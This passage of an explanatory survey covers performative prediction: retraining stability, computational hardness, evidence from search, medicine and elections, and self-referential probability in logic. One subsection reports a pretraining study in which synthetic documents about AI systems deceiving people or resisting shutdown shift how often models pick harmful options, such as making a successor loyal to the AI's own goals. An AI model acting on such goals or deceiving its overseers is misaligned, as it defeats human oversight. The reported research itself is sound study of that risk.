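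Hardt also shows how to recover the missing numbers. Each change in the penalised predictions is b/(1 + δ) times the one before. For video A, the first two changes are 0.40 and 0.24, a ratio of 0.6, and multiplying by 1 + δ = 5 gives b = 3. The platform can then calculate the quality term after only two rounds. Another method rescales the predictions to a fixed overall size before each deployment. It recovers the direction of the signal for any positive b, though more slowly as b grows relative to a.

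The ranking result requires the feedback to be equally strong for every video. Hardt extends the convergence proof to feedback that varies between videos, but each video then converges to as/(1 + δ − b) with its own b. With a = 1 and δ = 4, a video of quality 1 and b = 3 ends up at 0.5, ahead of a video of quality 1.5 and b = 1 at 0.375. If some videos gain much more than others from prominent placement, retraining can therefore converge to the wrong order.

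The same reasoning covers language models trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. If 10% of each new training set is fresh human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by 10% a round. If developers also keep all the earlier text, and each addition is still 10% human text, the gap shrinks much more slowly. Halving it eventually takes about a thousand times as many rounds as have already passed. These results assume unlimited data and perfect training, so they leave out the errors that build up when each model learns from a finite sample.

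### The difficulty of finding a stable model

A penalty changes the problem the operator is solving, and Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a penalty strong enough to bring ρ below 1 may eliminate the stable points that mattered. They ask how hard it is to find a stable model of the original problem when ρ is above 1. If the loss is convex and the parameters have fixed limits, a stable model exists for any finite sensitivity, but retraining may not reach it.

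Their answer uses PPAD, the class of search problems that a computer can quickly translate into the following one. In a network of one-way links, each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given a point with a link out but none in, the task is to find another point where a path starts or ends. There must be one, because the network is finite and the path from the given point can't return to a point it has already visited. But the network may have 2ⁿ points for a description of length n, so following the path could take too long to be practical. A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as difficult as every problem in PPAD. A well-known PPAD-hard problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Nobody has found a fast method for PPAD-hard problems, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

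Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard even when ρ is only slightly above 1. If η is the permitted error, the problem is already hard when ρ can be as large as about 1 + η/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for an error of 0.001. The result holds even for squared error and data that depend on the parameters through a linear formula plus a constant. In that case, one could find a stable model by solving a set of linear equations if the parameters had no limits. When they do, each parameter may be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

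The proof turns a hard fixed-point problem into a retraining problem with only mild sensitivity. Let T be a function whose fixed point is hard to find, and suppose that deploying θ produces the data (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), where λ is small. Under squared error, a model is stable exactly when T(θ) = θ. Most of the weight is on θ, so the data's sensitivity to the model is barely above 1. But a small λ also makes a poor solution look nearly stable, so the permitted error and the distance of ρ from 1 have to shrink together.

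The paper also proves a result that doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. If an algorithm can learn about the problem only by choosing a model and seeing what retraining would produce, the number of trials it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters, however it chooses each model.

Both results concern the hardest problems with many parameters. The epidemic warning with k = 10 has ρ = 2.5, but it involves only one number, so the agency could find the correct forecast by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Hardt's model also has a stable point that is easy to calculate for any b other than 1. The threshold is also not exact, because Anagnostides and colleagues give a fast algorithm that still works when ρ exceeds 1 by a very small amount, roughly the fourth power of the permitted error.

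### Mixtures of models and few deployments

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, September 2026) avoids the hardness result by letting the operator choose a model at random. It builds on *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, February 2026). A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss than the mixture on the pooled data that the mixture produces.

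The example with the jump at one half has no stable model, but it has nearly stable mixtures. If an operator chooses with equal probability between a model that predicts 0.5 and one that predicts 0.49, the outcome is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the pooled data contain equal numbers of each. The mixture's average squared error is about 0.255, and the best single model for the pooled data, which predicts 0.5, has an error of 0.25. The mixture is therefore stable to within about 0.005. This is weaker than a self-consistent forecast, since anyone who knows which model the operator drew also knows the outcome.

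The February paper found such mixtures with "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. That guarantee holds for any sequence of data, including data that the algorithm has influenced. An equal mixture of all the deployed models is therefore nearly stable. But the number of deployments required grows as a power of 1/η, where η is the permitted error. Farina and Perdomo point out that a large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year.

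The September algorithm needs about d × log(1/η) deployments for a model with d parameters and a permitted error of η, ignoring smaller factors. It deploys a model, measures the slope of the average loss on the resulting data, and uses that slope to rule out part of the remaining range of parameters. With one parameter, this resembles the halving method that would work for the health agency. After enough cuts, the algorithm calculates how much weight to give each model it has tried, without deploying any more. Reducing the permitted error from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles log(1/η) but multiplies 1/η by a hundred. Farina and Perdomo also prove that when the permitted error is small, no algorithm can use substantially fewer deployments on every problem.

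The algorithm makes no assumption about how the data respond to the model. The researchers consider this essential because decisions often involve thresholds, as when doctors treat every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a fixed level. They argue that such rules make the data distribution jump as the model changes. The jump is clearest when many patients have the same predicted risk and cross the threshold together. If risks vary smoothly across patients, the data as a whole may change gradually.

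When ρ is at most 1, the operator can deploy a single model instead of repeatedly choosing one at random. Farina and Perdomo prove that averaging the parameters in the mixture their algorithm finds gives a stable model, to within the same error. This holds even at ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining can fail, and the number of deployments needed doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1.

The loss still has to be convex in the parameters. Farina and Perdomo construct a non-convex loss, bounded between 0 and 1, for which every mixture misses stability by at least 0.25. Neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the guarantee doesn't extend to retraining all of a network's parameters.

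## How strongly real forecasts move their outcomes

Perdomo and colleagues chose how strongly the loan applicants in their simulation responded to the bank's model. Only measurement can show whether real people respond strongly enough to stop retraining from converging, or to leave a forecaster with no correct forecast or with several. The best measurements come from online search, where one company makes a huge number of small predictions and an experimenter can vary them at random.

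### Search rankings

A search engine's ranking is a kind of forecast, since the top result is the one its model rates most relevant. The ranking also affects what people click. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this effect in *An engine not a camera* with a browser extension that 85 volunteers installed. For each search, the extension randomly chose an arrangement, such as the usual order or one with the top two results swapped, and applied it before the page appeared. Over five months it recorded 45,625 usable clicks, almost 99% of them on Google.

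Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place but only 24% when it appeared one place lower, a drop of 44%. It lost more than half its clicks when it appeared two places lower. For searches that brought up a shopping box, the researchers estimate that adding ads and boxes and moving the top result down one place together reduced its clicks by 66%, though such searches made up only 3.2% of the data.

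The researchers treat these figures as a lower bound on Google's performative power, meaning the largest average change in people's behaviour that it could cause by changing its algorithm. The effect seems to be weaker for advertisements. Moving a Google search result from second place to first raises its clicks by about 79%, while *Performative Power* (2022), which introduced the concept, cites an observational estimate of 21% for the same move with an advertisement.

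In every arrangement the volunteers saw, the first result got the most clicks on average. An operator who ranked results by raw clicks would have little reason to change any of these orders, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them all as close to performatively stable. Some orders were still better than others. Google's usual top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did there, so an operator who compared results in the same position could tell which was more relevant.

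The researchers recruited the volunteers personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for other users. The experiment also changed one search at a time. If a search engine put worse results first for months, people might learn to scroll past them, and the effect would shrink.

### Accurate medical predictions that harm patients

In medicine, a prediction can decide who receives treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer people because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival. Fast-growing tumours are deadlier but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating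 the patients who benefit.

The paper's main text gives no figures for this example, so the ones here are invented to illustrate it. Suppose 70 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive with or without radiotherapy. Of another 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 50 survive with radiotherapy but only 30 without it. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a survival probability of 0.7 for the slow-growing tumours and 0.5 for the fast-growing ones, and the hospital treats patients whose predicted probability is above 0.6.

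| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 200 | 100 |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC, a common measure of medical models, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died. Ties count as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here the model leads to twenty more deaths, but its AUC improves because the two groups now differ more.

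A calibration check would reveal a problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survived. But if the hospital then retrained the model, the retrained model would predict 30% for that group. It would be calibrated and performatively stable, and the hospital would still be withholding a treatment that works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both on the old records and after deployment can't have improved treatment, because it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference.

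A model's AUC can fall because its predictions helped patients. If doctors give a preventive drug to the patients with the highest predicted risk of a heart attack, and the drug works, those patients' risk moves closer to everyone else's. The model is then worse at separating patients who have heart attacks from those who don't.

These rules produce reaction functions with jumps. For the fast-growing tumours, survival is 0.5 if the prediction is above the cut-off and 0.3 otherwise. With a cut-off of 0.6, only a prediction of 0.3 is self-consistent, but with a cut-off of 0.4, both 0.3 and 0.5 are. The heart drug makes the function jump downwards instead. If the drug cuts a patient's risk from 20% to 10% and doctors prescribe it when the predicted risk is above 15%, no prediction is correct, as with the school-closing rule.

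Van Amsterdam and colleagues support their argument with proofs and simulations, not patient data. In the simulations, harmful models with a rising AUC appeared even when treatment effects were moderate, but this doesn't show how many hospitals use such models. The researchers recommend trials that give the model to some randomly chosen caregivers and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients.

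Hospital records may not reveal the harm. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because they predict a poor outcome. The patients then die, so the doctors can't learn whether any of them would have recovered. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a hypothetical example about ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refused ECMO to every group with a predicted survival below 10%, it might not notice when better technology made the treatment worthwhile for those groups.

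### Prediction markets and elections

Traders on a prediction market buy contracts that pay out if an event happens, so people often read the price as the event's probability. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), traders on the platform Polymarket traded about $3.6 billion on the winner of the 2024 US presidential election. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that prediction market prices can affect elections as well as predict them, mainly by influencing donors, journalists and party officials.

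The paper's evidence is about how prices moved. After the televised debate in June 2024, the price of a Trump victory on Polymarket jumped 11 percentage points, but four hours later it was only 2 points above where it started. After the attempted assassination of Trump in July, it jumped about the same amount and stayed there. Nechepurenko expects a price change to influence people more if it lasts, if most traders are buying on the same side, and if no small group dominates the trading. An index that combines these factors is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt.

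The index doesn't measure how anyone responded to the prices. Some of its inputs are also judgements. The underlying studies don't report how concentrated the trading was, so Nechepurenko treats concentration as moderate for every event.

The hardest problem in measuring a forecast's effect is that traders, donors and voters all react to the same news. The market's probability that Joe Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% before the debate to about 50% the next day, and he withdrew in July. Party officials had watched the debate too, so they might have acted the same way without the market. Self-defeating effects are equally hard to establish. Forecasts in October 2016 gave Hillary Clinton an 84–90% chance of winning. She may have lost because confident supporters stayed at home, or the forecasts may simply have been wrong.

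Nechepurenko acknowledges that the size of the effect is unknown. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* suggests that poor odds could discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, but doesn't measure this. On this evidence, the reaction function for election odds could slope up, slope down or be almost flat.

An experimenter could show different odds to randomly chosen groups of voters and compare their turnout. That would measure the effect of seeing a number, but not the whole effect Nechepurenko has in mind, which also depends on donors and officials knowing that everyone else has seen the same number.

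### Separating a model's influence from other changes

An operator who sees the data change after deploying a model faces the same difficulty, because such changes rarely have a single cause, as *Partially Performative Prediction* points out. Statistical methods for this problem are very new. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe *Statistical Inference under Performativity* as the first paper to establish methods such as confidence intervals for data that predictions have influenced.

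The most direct test is to assign predictions at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, calculate how many cases this takes when there are two possible predictions. If the outcome has probability a after one prediction and b after the other, each group needs about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases. For the fast-growing tumours, with survival of 0.5 and 0.3, this gives about 46 patients per group. If the probabilities were 0.50 and 0.49, it would give about 19,200. Even these numbers are optimistic, because they are the point at which the expected difference just reaches statistical significance. A test of that size would miss the effect about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes roughly twice as many cases.

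The calculation also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. If a prediction helps half the people and harms the other half equally, the averages don't change and the test detects no effect. In medicine, giving random predictions also raises an ethical obstacle because patients may be treated at random as a result.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for whether predictions influence later cases in a continuous stream. A lender's approvals, for example, might encourage similar people to apply. To run the test, the lender divides applicants into bands by some feature, such as income, then approves alternate bands and rejects the others, regardless of merit. After a fixed number of applications, it swaps the approved and rejected bands. If the lender's decisions are changing who applies, the mix of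 applicants should shift with the swaps, whereas a change with another cause, such as a recession, usually won't.

The researchers tried the test on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. They also added artificial feedback to three real datasets because they knew of no real dataset with confirmed feedback of this kind. In the loan and drinking water data, the test almost always detected the feedback, except at its weakest. It failed on the card fraud data, where only 0.17% of cases were fraudulent. Without feedback, it raised a false alarm in up to 20% of runs, which is high for a test with a 1% significance level.

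Gower-Winter and colleagues also found that the test has to run before the deployed model reaches a stable point. After that, the model's influence no longer changes the data, so there is no drift to detect. Steady data therefore can't show that a model has no influence.

### Text that predicts how AI systems behave

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict a huge body of text, some of which describes AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such descriptions can be self-fulfilling in *Alignment Pretraining*, which they call the first controlled study of the question.

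The researchers trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. For two of the models, they added artificial documents, such as news articles and stories in which AI systems behave badly or well, which made up about 1% of the training text. They then gave the models 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI system designing its successor must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

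| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence is much stronger for good behaviour than for bad. Training on documents about well-behaved AI reduced harmful choices even on questions the documents didn't cover, so the model hadn't just memorised the answers. Documents about badly behaved AI produced a small rise in harmful choices, six points, which didn't carry over to other questions. The researchers trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs might explain part of that rise. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter also removed neutral material.

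All four models were then trained further in the same way as chat assistants. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also ended up less harmful than the ordinary one, which is the opposite of a self-fulfilling effect. However, bad examples added only late in pretraining did cause a lasting increase in harmful choices. The models were far smaller than today's leading systems, and choosing between two answers may not predict how a model would act during a long task.

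This loop works differently from one in which people read a forecast and act on it. A depositor who reads that a bank will fail withdraws money to avoid losing it. Training adjusts a language model's parameters so that it predicts text better. If the text shows AI assistants deceiving people, a model that is later told it is an AI assistant may produce deception too, even if it has no stake in the outcome.

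The loop is also slower, because text about existing models influences models that developers train later. It is complete only if people then write about the new models' behaviour and developers train on that writing. Tice and colleagues tested only the step from text to behaviour. They varied the amount and kind of text but didn't state a probability that AI systems would misbehave, so their results don't provide a reaction function f(p) to compare with p.

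### How much of the curve researchers have measured

None of these studies measured a whole reaction function. Most experiments compare two or three conditions, which can show that a forecast has an effect but not how many forecasts are self-consistent. Suppose an experimenter tests the school-closing rule by announcing probabilities of 0 and 1, and finds that the probability of an epidemic is then 0.9 and 0.1, respectively. The straight line f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p gives the same two results, but it has a self-consistent forecast at 0.5, while the school-closing rule has none.

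Testing only the two extreme announcements also can't show how steep the curve is between them. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the average slope across the whole range can't exceed 1 in size, even if part of the curve is steep enough to stop retraining from converging. To estimate f to within five percentage points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, an experimenter would need about 380 cases for each announcement, or about 4,200 in total. A search engine can collect that many very quickly, but presidential elections are too infrequent to provide them.

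The search experiment is the best evidence that several self-consistent forecasts can exist in practice, although it tested only a few rankings. Cases with no self-consistent forecast are plausible wherever doctors or officials act at a fixed cut-off and their action reduces the predicted risk. Many medical protocols use fixed cut-offs, but showing that no forecast is self-consistent would require measuring outcomes on both sides of a cut-off. Election odds may well have so little influence that only one forecast is self-consistent, but nobody has measured their effect well enough to know.

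## Sentences that speak of their own probability

When a sentence is about its own probability, its meaning determines its reaction function, so nobody needs to measure that function. Any formal language that can express basic arithmetic and treats probability as a property of sentences contains such sentences, so replacing English with a more precise language would not necessarily avoid them.

### How arithmetic produces the sentence π

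Logicians usually start from a language with symbols for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, and the standard axioms, known as Peano arithmetic. Statements in this language are about numbers, so to talk about sentences, logicians give every expression its own code number by a rule that a computer could follow. Kurt Gödel introduced this technique. If ⌜A⌝ is the code number of sentence A, and the language has a symbol P for probability, then P(⌜A⌝) ≥ 1/2 means that A has a probability of at least one half.

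Semantic diagonalization is a way of constructing a sentence that is provably equivalent to a statement about itself. It rests on the diagonal lemma. Let F be any property of numbers that the language can express. According to the lemma, there is a sentence D for which one can prove, from the axioms of arithmetic alone,

D ↔ F(⌜D⌝),

where ↔ means "is true exactly when". The proof builds D in four steps.

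1. Take a formula with a blank in it, such as "v is even", where v marks the blank. Let sub(m, n) be the code number of the sentence that results from writing the number n in the blank of formula number m. This is a mechanical operation on symbols, so the language of arithmetic can define it.
2. The formula F(sub(v, v)) also has a blank, so it has a code number too. Call that number m.
3. Let D be the sentence F(sub(m, m)), which results from writing m in the blank of formula number m.
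4. By the definition in step 1, sub(m, m) is then the code number of D itself. One can verify this by calculation, so one can prove that D is true exactly when F(⌜D⌝) is.

If F is the property of not having a probability of at least 1/2, the lemma produces the probabilistic liar, which Campbell-Moore calls π:

π ↔ not (P(⌜π⌝) ≥ 1/2).

In English, π is the sentence "The probability of π is not at least 1/2." The wording is "not at least 1/2" rather than "below 1/2" because the two may differ in theories that give a sentence no single probability. If F is the property of having a probability of at least 1/2, the lemma produces a sentence η that is true exactly when its own probability is at least 1/2, like the claim that the yoga pupil will manage the handstand.

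Strictly speaking, π is about a number, which is the code for π itself. The equivalence between π and a claim about π's probability is a theorem of arithmetic, so anyone who is certain of basic arithmetic has to accept that equivalence.

### The conflict between coherence and self-knowledge

In 2013 the philosopher Michael Caie used a sentence like π to show that two apparently modest requirements on a rational person conflict. The first is probabilistic coherence, which requires the person's credences to obey the axioms of probability. The argument uses only two consequences of those axioms, that provably equivalent sentences get the same credence and that the credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1. The second is introspection, which requires the person to be certain and correct about whether their credence in any given sentence is at least 1/2.

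Let P stand for this person's own credences. Campbell-Moore gives the derivation in a form close to this one.

1. Suppose that the person's credence in π is at least 1/2. By introspection, they are certain that it is at least 1/2.
2. By coherence, they have credence 0 in the claim that it is not at least 1/2.
3. That claim is provably equivalent to π, so their credence in π is also 0, which contradicts step 1.
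4. Suppose instead that their credence in π is not at least 1/2. By introspection, they are certain that it is not.
5. That claim is again equivalent to π, so their credence in π is 1, which contradicts step 4.

Every possible credence in π therefore leads to a contradiction. Schechter points out in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* that Caie's own version doesn't require certainty, only that the person be more than 50% confident of which side of 1/2 their credence is on. The premise is still demanding, because the person has to tell a credence of 0.5 from one of 0.4999. The argument also relies on ordinary logic, since it assumes that the credence either is or is not at least 1/2 and reasons through both cases.

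The conflict disappears if the person's self-knowledge is slightly imprecise. Campbell-Moore describes a proof by Paul Christiano and colleagues that coherence is compatible with a form of introspection restricted to open intervals, which exclude their endpoints. A person could then have a credence of exactly 1/2 in π and be certain that this credence lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but only 1/2 confident that it is at least 1/2.

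Caie took the conflict as a reason to doubt that rational credences must be coherent, and supported this with an argument about accuracy. Bowen recommends suspending judgment on π. Giving up introspection may seem easier, since people are often wrong about their own minds, and it does help with π. If there are two possible worlds, and a person in either one is certain of being in the other, then π can be true in one world and false in the other without contradiction.

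But Campbell-Moore shows that giving up introspection doesn't solve the problem in general, using a sentence that the logician Vann McGee devised in 1985. The sentence, γ, is true exactly when at least one claim is false in the endless series "γ is certain", "it is certain that γ is certain", and so on. If γ were false, every claim in the series would be true. Each claim after the first is that the one before it is certain, so every claim would also be certain. If being certain of each claim in an endless list makes a person certain of the whole list, it would then be certain that γ is false. But the first claim is that γ is certain, which is a contradiction, so γ must be true. The same reasoning holds in every possible world, so γ is certain, it is certain that γ is certain, and so on. Every claim in the series is therefore true, which makes γ false.

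This argument does not use introspection. It rules out ordinary single-number credences in every model with finitely many possible worlds, and in every infinite model whose probabilities are countably additive. Countable additivity means that for any endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities, the probability that one of them holds is the sum of their probabilities. To give all these sentences a meaning, a theory has to change something other than introspection.

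### Kripke's construction and ranges of values

The philosopher Saul Kripke proposed in 1975 that some sentences never receive a truth value. His construction starts with no truth values assigned and adds them in stages. The first stage settles sentences that don't mention truth, such as "0 = 0". The next stage can then settle "'0 = 0' is true", and so on. A sentence of the form "A or B" becomes true once either part is true, and false once both parts are false. Otherwise it has no value.

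Later stages add truth values but never change earlier ones, so the process reaches a point, possibly after infinitely many stages, where another stage adds nothing. This is the least fixed point, and any sentence with a truth value there has the same value at every other fixed point. The liar has no value there, because it would need to have a value already before it could be given one.

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) extends this construction to probability. The model has a set of possible worlds and specifies how probable a person in each world considers the others. Suppose someone gives a probability of one third to each of three worlds, and that so far sentence A is true in one, false in another and without a value in the third. It is already true that A's probability is at least 0.3, and already false that it is at least 0.7, because A can't be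 true in more than two of the worlds. The claim that it is at least 0.5 has no value yet, because it depends on the third world. If A never gets a value there, its probability remains a range from 1/3 to 2/3.

The simplest model for π has a single world, so the person is certain of every ordinary fact. Before anyone has evaluated π, its range is 0 to 1. The claim that its probability is at least 1/2 would become true if the bottom of the range rose to 1/2, and false if the top fell below 1/2. Neither has happened, so π gets no value at the next stage, and its range at the least fixed point is still 0 to 1. Starting from a different evaluation doesn't give π a value at a fixed point either. If π were true, its probability would be 1, which would make it false.

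At the least fixed point, η also has a range from 0 to 1. If the construction starts with η true, its probability is 1, which is at least 1/2, so η remains true. If the construction starts with η false, η remains false. In this model, η therefore has three consistent evaluations, while π has only one.

Bank runs always have a correct forecast because their reaction function never falls, whereas the curve for π falls from 1 to 0. But π still has a fixed point under Kripke's ordering, which ranks stages by how many sentences have a value, because starting with more evaluated sentences never leads to fewer at the next stage.

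This approach gives up classical logic. Because neither π nor its negation has a value, "π or not π" has none either, and its probability is also a range from 0 to 1. *Paradox and Belief* (Caie, 2011) argues that anyone who gives up classical logic for the liar should also give it up for statements about what a rational person believes. If the liar is neither true nor false, then it should also be neither true nor false that a rational person believes it.

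Campbell-Moore prefers to restore classical logic at the end by counting every claim of the form "A's probability is at least r" as false unless the construction has made it true. The claim that π's probability is at least 1/2 then counts as false, so π holds in the final model. This is awkward because the model doesn't classify π as true, and π's probability still ranges from 0 to 1.

In return, Campbell-Moore can keep a form of introspection by restating the principle with the word "true": if it is true that a person's credence in A is at least r, they are certain that it is, and if it is true that their credence is not at least r, they are certain of that. The construction makes neither condition true for π, so the principle doesn't apply and no contradiction follows. Campbell-Moore also proves that a model satisfies the restated principle, whatever its ordinary facts, exactly when the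 people in it know their own credences in ordinary matters. This suggests that the new wording captures what introspection was meant to express.

Schechter presents a related paradox that is harder to avoid because it doesn't assume that every sentence is either true or false. Let L be true exactly when the rational credence in L is 0. The paradox uses the principle that one should have credence 0 in any claim of the form "A, and the rational credence in A is 0". If A is L, both halves of that claim are equivalent to L, so the rational credence in L is 0. But that is what L states, so this argument proves L, and the rational credence in a proved sentence is not 0. A supporter of Kripke's approach can reply that L has no rational credence, so the principle doesn't apply to it. Schechter points out that some apparently meaningful sentences would then have no rational credence.

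### Sets of probabilities

A supervaluational theory considers many interpretations of a language at once and counts a sentence as true if it is true under all of them. In Campbell-Moore's version, each interpretation is an ordinary assignment of probabilities. If P refers to a given assignment, one can work out which sentences are true in each world and then calculate their new probabilities. The reaction function for the whole language maps each assignment to these new probabilities. A set of assignments is stable if applying the function to all its members gives back the same set.

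In the model with one world, any probability for π below 1/2 makes π true, so its new probability is 1. Any other probability makes π false, so its new probability is 0. The set {0, 1} is stable because 0 leads to 1 and 1 leads to 0. Retraining alternated between the same two predictions in the example of Alice's promotion. For η, 0 leads to 0 and 1 leads to 1, so {0}, {1} and {0, 1} are all stable.

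Each assignment in a stable set obeys the usual axioms, so "π or not π" has probability 1 under all of them. The theory represents the person's attitude to π as a set of probabilities, called a credal set, instead of a single number. In the set {0, 1}, neither value is right by itself, since each leads to the other.

Some theorists would object to the gap in this set because they think a credal set should be convex, so that one containing 0 and 1 would also contain every number in between. Campbell-Moore leaves the gap because no assignment leads to a value such as 0.5 for π.

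Campbell-Moore credits Jack Spencer with a more serious objection, that a person with perfect self-knowledge should be able to recognise that their attitude is the set {0, 1}. If the language can describe such sets, the conflict returns. Let ρ be true exactly when some member of the person's credal set gives ρ a probability below 1/2, and suppose every member is certain of what the set contains. If ρ is true, every member gives it probability 1, so it is false. If ρ is false, every member gives it probability 0, so it is true. Campbell-Moore leaves this problem to future research.

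### Revising the value in stages

Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger independently developed the revision theory of truth, which keeps classical logic. It starts with an arbitrary guess about which sentences are true and repeatedly corrects it, rather than looking for a fixed point. Campbell-Moore studies two ways of extending this to probability. One calculates each new probability from the latest stage alone, using the same reaction function as the supervaluational theory. The other, which builds on work by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, uses the proportion of earlier stages at which the sentence was true. The table applies both rules to π, starting from a probability of 0.

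| Stage | Latest stage only | Proportion of earlier stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 1 | 3/7 |

If only the latest stage counts, the probability of π alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If all the earlier stages count, each has less effect as the record grows, much like the health agency's smaller corrections, and the probability approaches 1/2. But 1/2 isn't a correct value for π, because π is false when its probability is exactly 1/2. Under either rule, the probability of η stays on the same side of 1/2 as it started. For example, it goes to 0 and stays there if it starts at 0.3, and goes to 1 if it starts at 0.7.

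Revision theorists then continue past all the finite stages to a limit stage that summarizes them. Under the proportion rule, π has probability 1/2 at the limit stage, which makes it false there. Since the count restarts at each limit stage, its probability at the next stage is 0 and the fluctuation resumes.

With the other rule, the probability alternates endlessly between 0 and 1, and its value at the limit stage depends on how one summarises that alternation. Campbell-Moore's preferred method roughly preserves whatever the earlier stages have settled, as long as a limit can preserve it. Those stages have settled that the probability is either 0 or 1, so it is one of these at the limit stage, but the method leaves open which. An alternative method takes a kind of long-run average and gives 1/2. Whichever method one chooses, the value changes again at the next stage.

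Revision theory therefore gives a coherent set of single-number probabilities at each stage after the first, but the revising never finishes. The limit stages are also flawed, because every claim in an infinite list can have probability 1 there while the claim that at least one of them is false also has probability 1. According to Campbell-Moore, the theory by Christiano and colleagues has a similar flaw.

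A sentence that is partly about an ordinary fact shows the differences between the three theories more clearly. Suppose someone will draw a ball from an urn of 100 balls, 10 of which are red. Let σ be the sentence "The ball is red, or the probability of σ is not at least 1/2." If the probability of σ is below 1/2, σ is certain to be true. Otherwise, σ is true only if the ball is red. Its reaction function is therefore the school-closing rule with 1 in place of 0.9.

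| | π | η | σ | What the theory gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kripke's construction | Range from 0 to 1 | Range from 0 to 1, or 0, or 1 | Range from 0.1 to 1 | Classical logic for some sentences |
| Sets of probabilities | {0, 1} | {0}, {1} or {0, 1} | {0.1, 1} | A single number |
| Revision from the latest stage | Alternates between 0 and 1 | Stays at 0 or at 1 | Alternates between 0.1 and 1 | A final answer |

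For σ, the set is more informative than the range because the set excludes values, such as 0.5, that no probability for σ would produce. The revision sequence has the same two numbers as the set, but their order depends on an arbitrary starting guess.

### Banning the sentences

A simpler response is to design the language so that nobody can form π. One design follows the logician Alfred Tarski's treatment of truth and uses a series of languages. The first has no terms for probability, the second describes the probabilities of sentences in the first, the third describes those of sentences in the second, and so on. Because a probability term applies only to sentences at lower levels, no sentence can be about its own probability. Logicians call such languages typed, and call a language type-free if one probability term applies to all its sentences.

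Another design treats "the probability that ... is at least 1/2" as an operator, a phrase that turns one sentence into a longer one, as "not" does. The operator can apply to sentences that already contain it, so one can still assign a probability to the claim that rain is probable. But because it applies to sentences themselves and not to their code numbers, the diagonal lemma can't produce π.

Campbell-Moore replies that these designs also exclude ordinary claims, such as "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief", meaning credences above 0 and below 1. To express this, a language must refer to all of Billy's beliefs at once, including any about probability. The operator language can't easily do this, and the hierarchy requires choosing a level and leaving out the beliefs above it. People also talk about the chance of an event without separating it into a different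 kind of chance for each level of language.

Campbell-Moore also considers adding "for some proposition" and "for every proposition" to the operator language. On one common reading of these phrases, the language can then express truth for all its own sentences, which brings back self-reference. The hierarchy has another problem. Schechter describes a version in which each level's credence is 0 for any sentence that mentions credences of that level or higher, so two provably equivalent sentences can have different credences just because only one of them mentions such credences.

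Whether a sentence is paradoxical can depend on facts the speaker doesn't know. In Campbell-Moore's example, Smith, a candidate in an election campaign, remarks that he has little confidence in any statement the next Prime Minister makes that day. The remark is harmless unless Smith wins, in which case it applies to itself and behaves like π. A rule against such remarks would either ban the harmless ones too or be impossible to apply until the election result was known.

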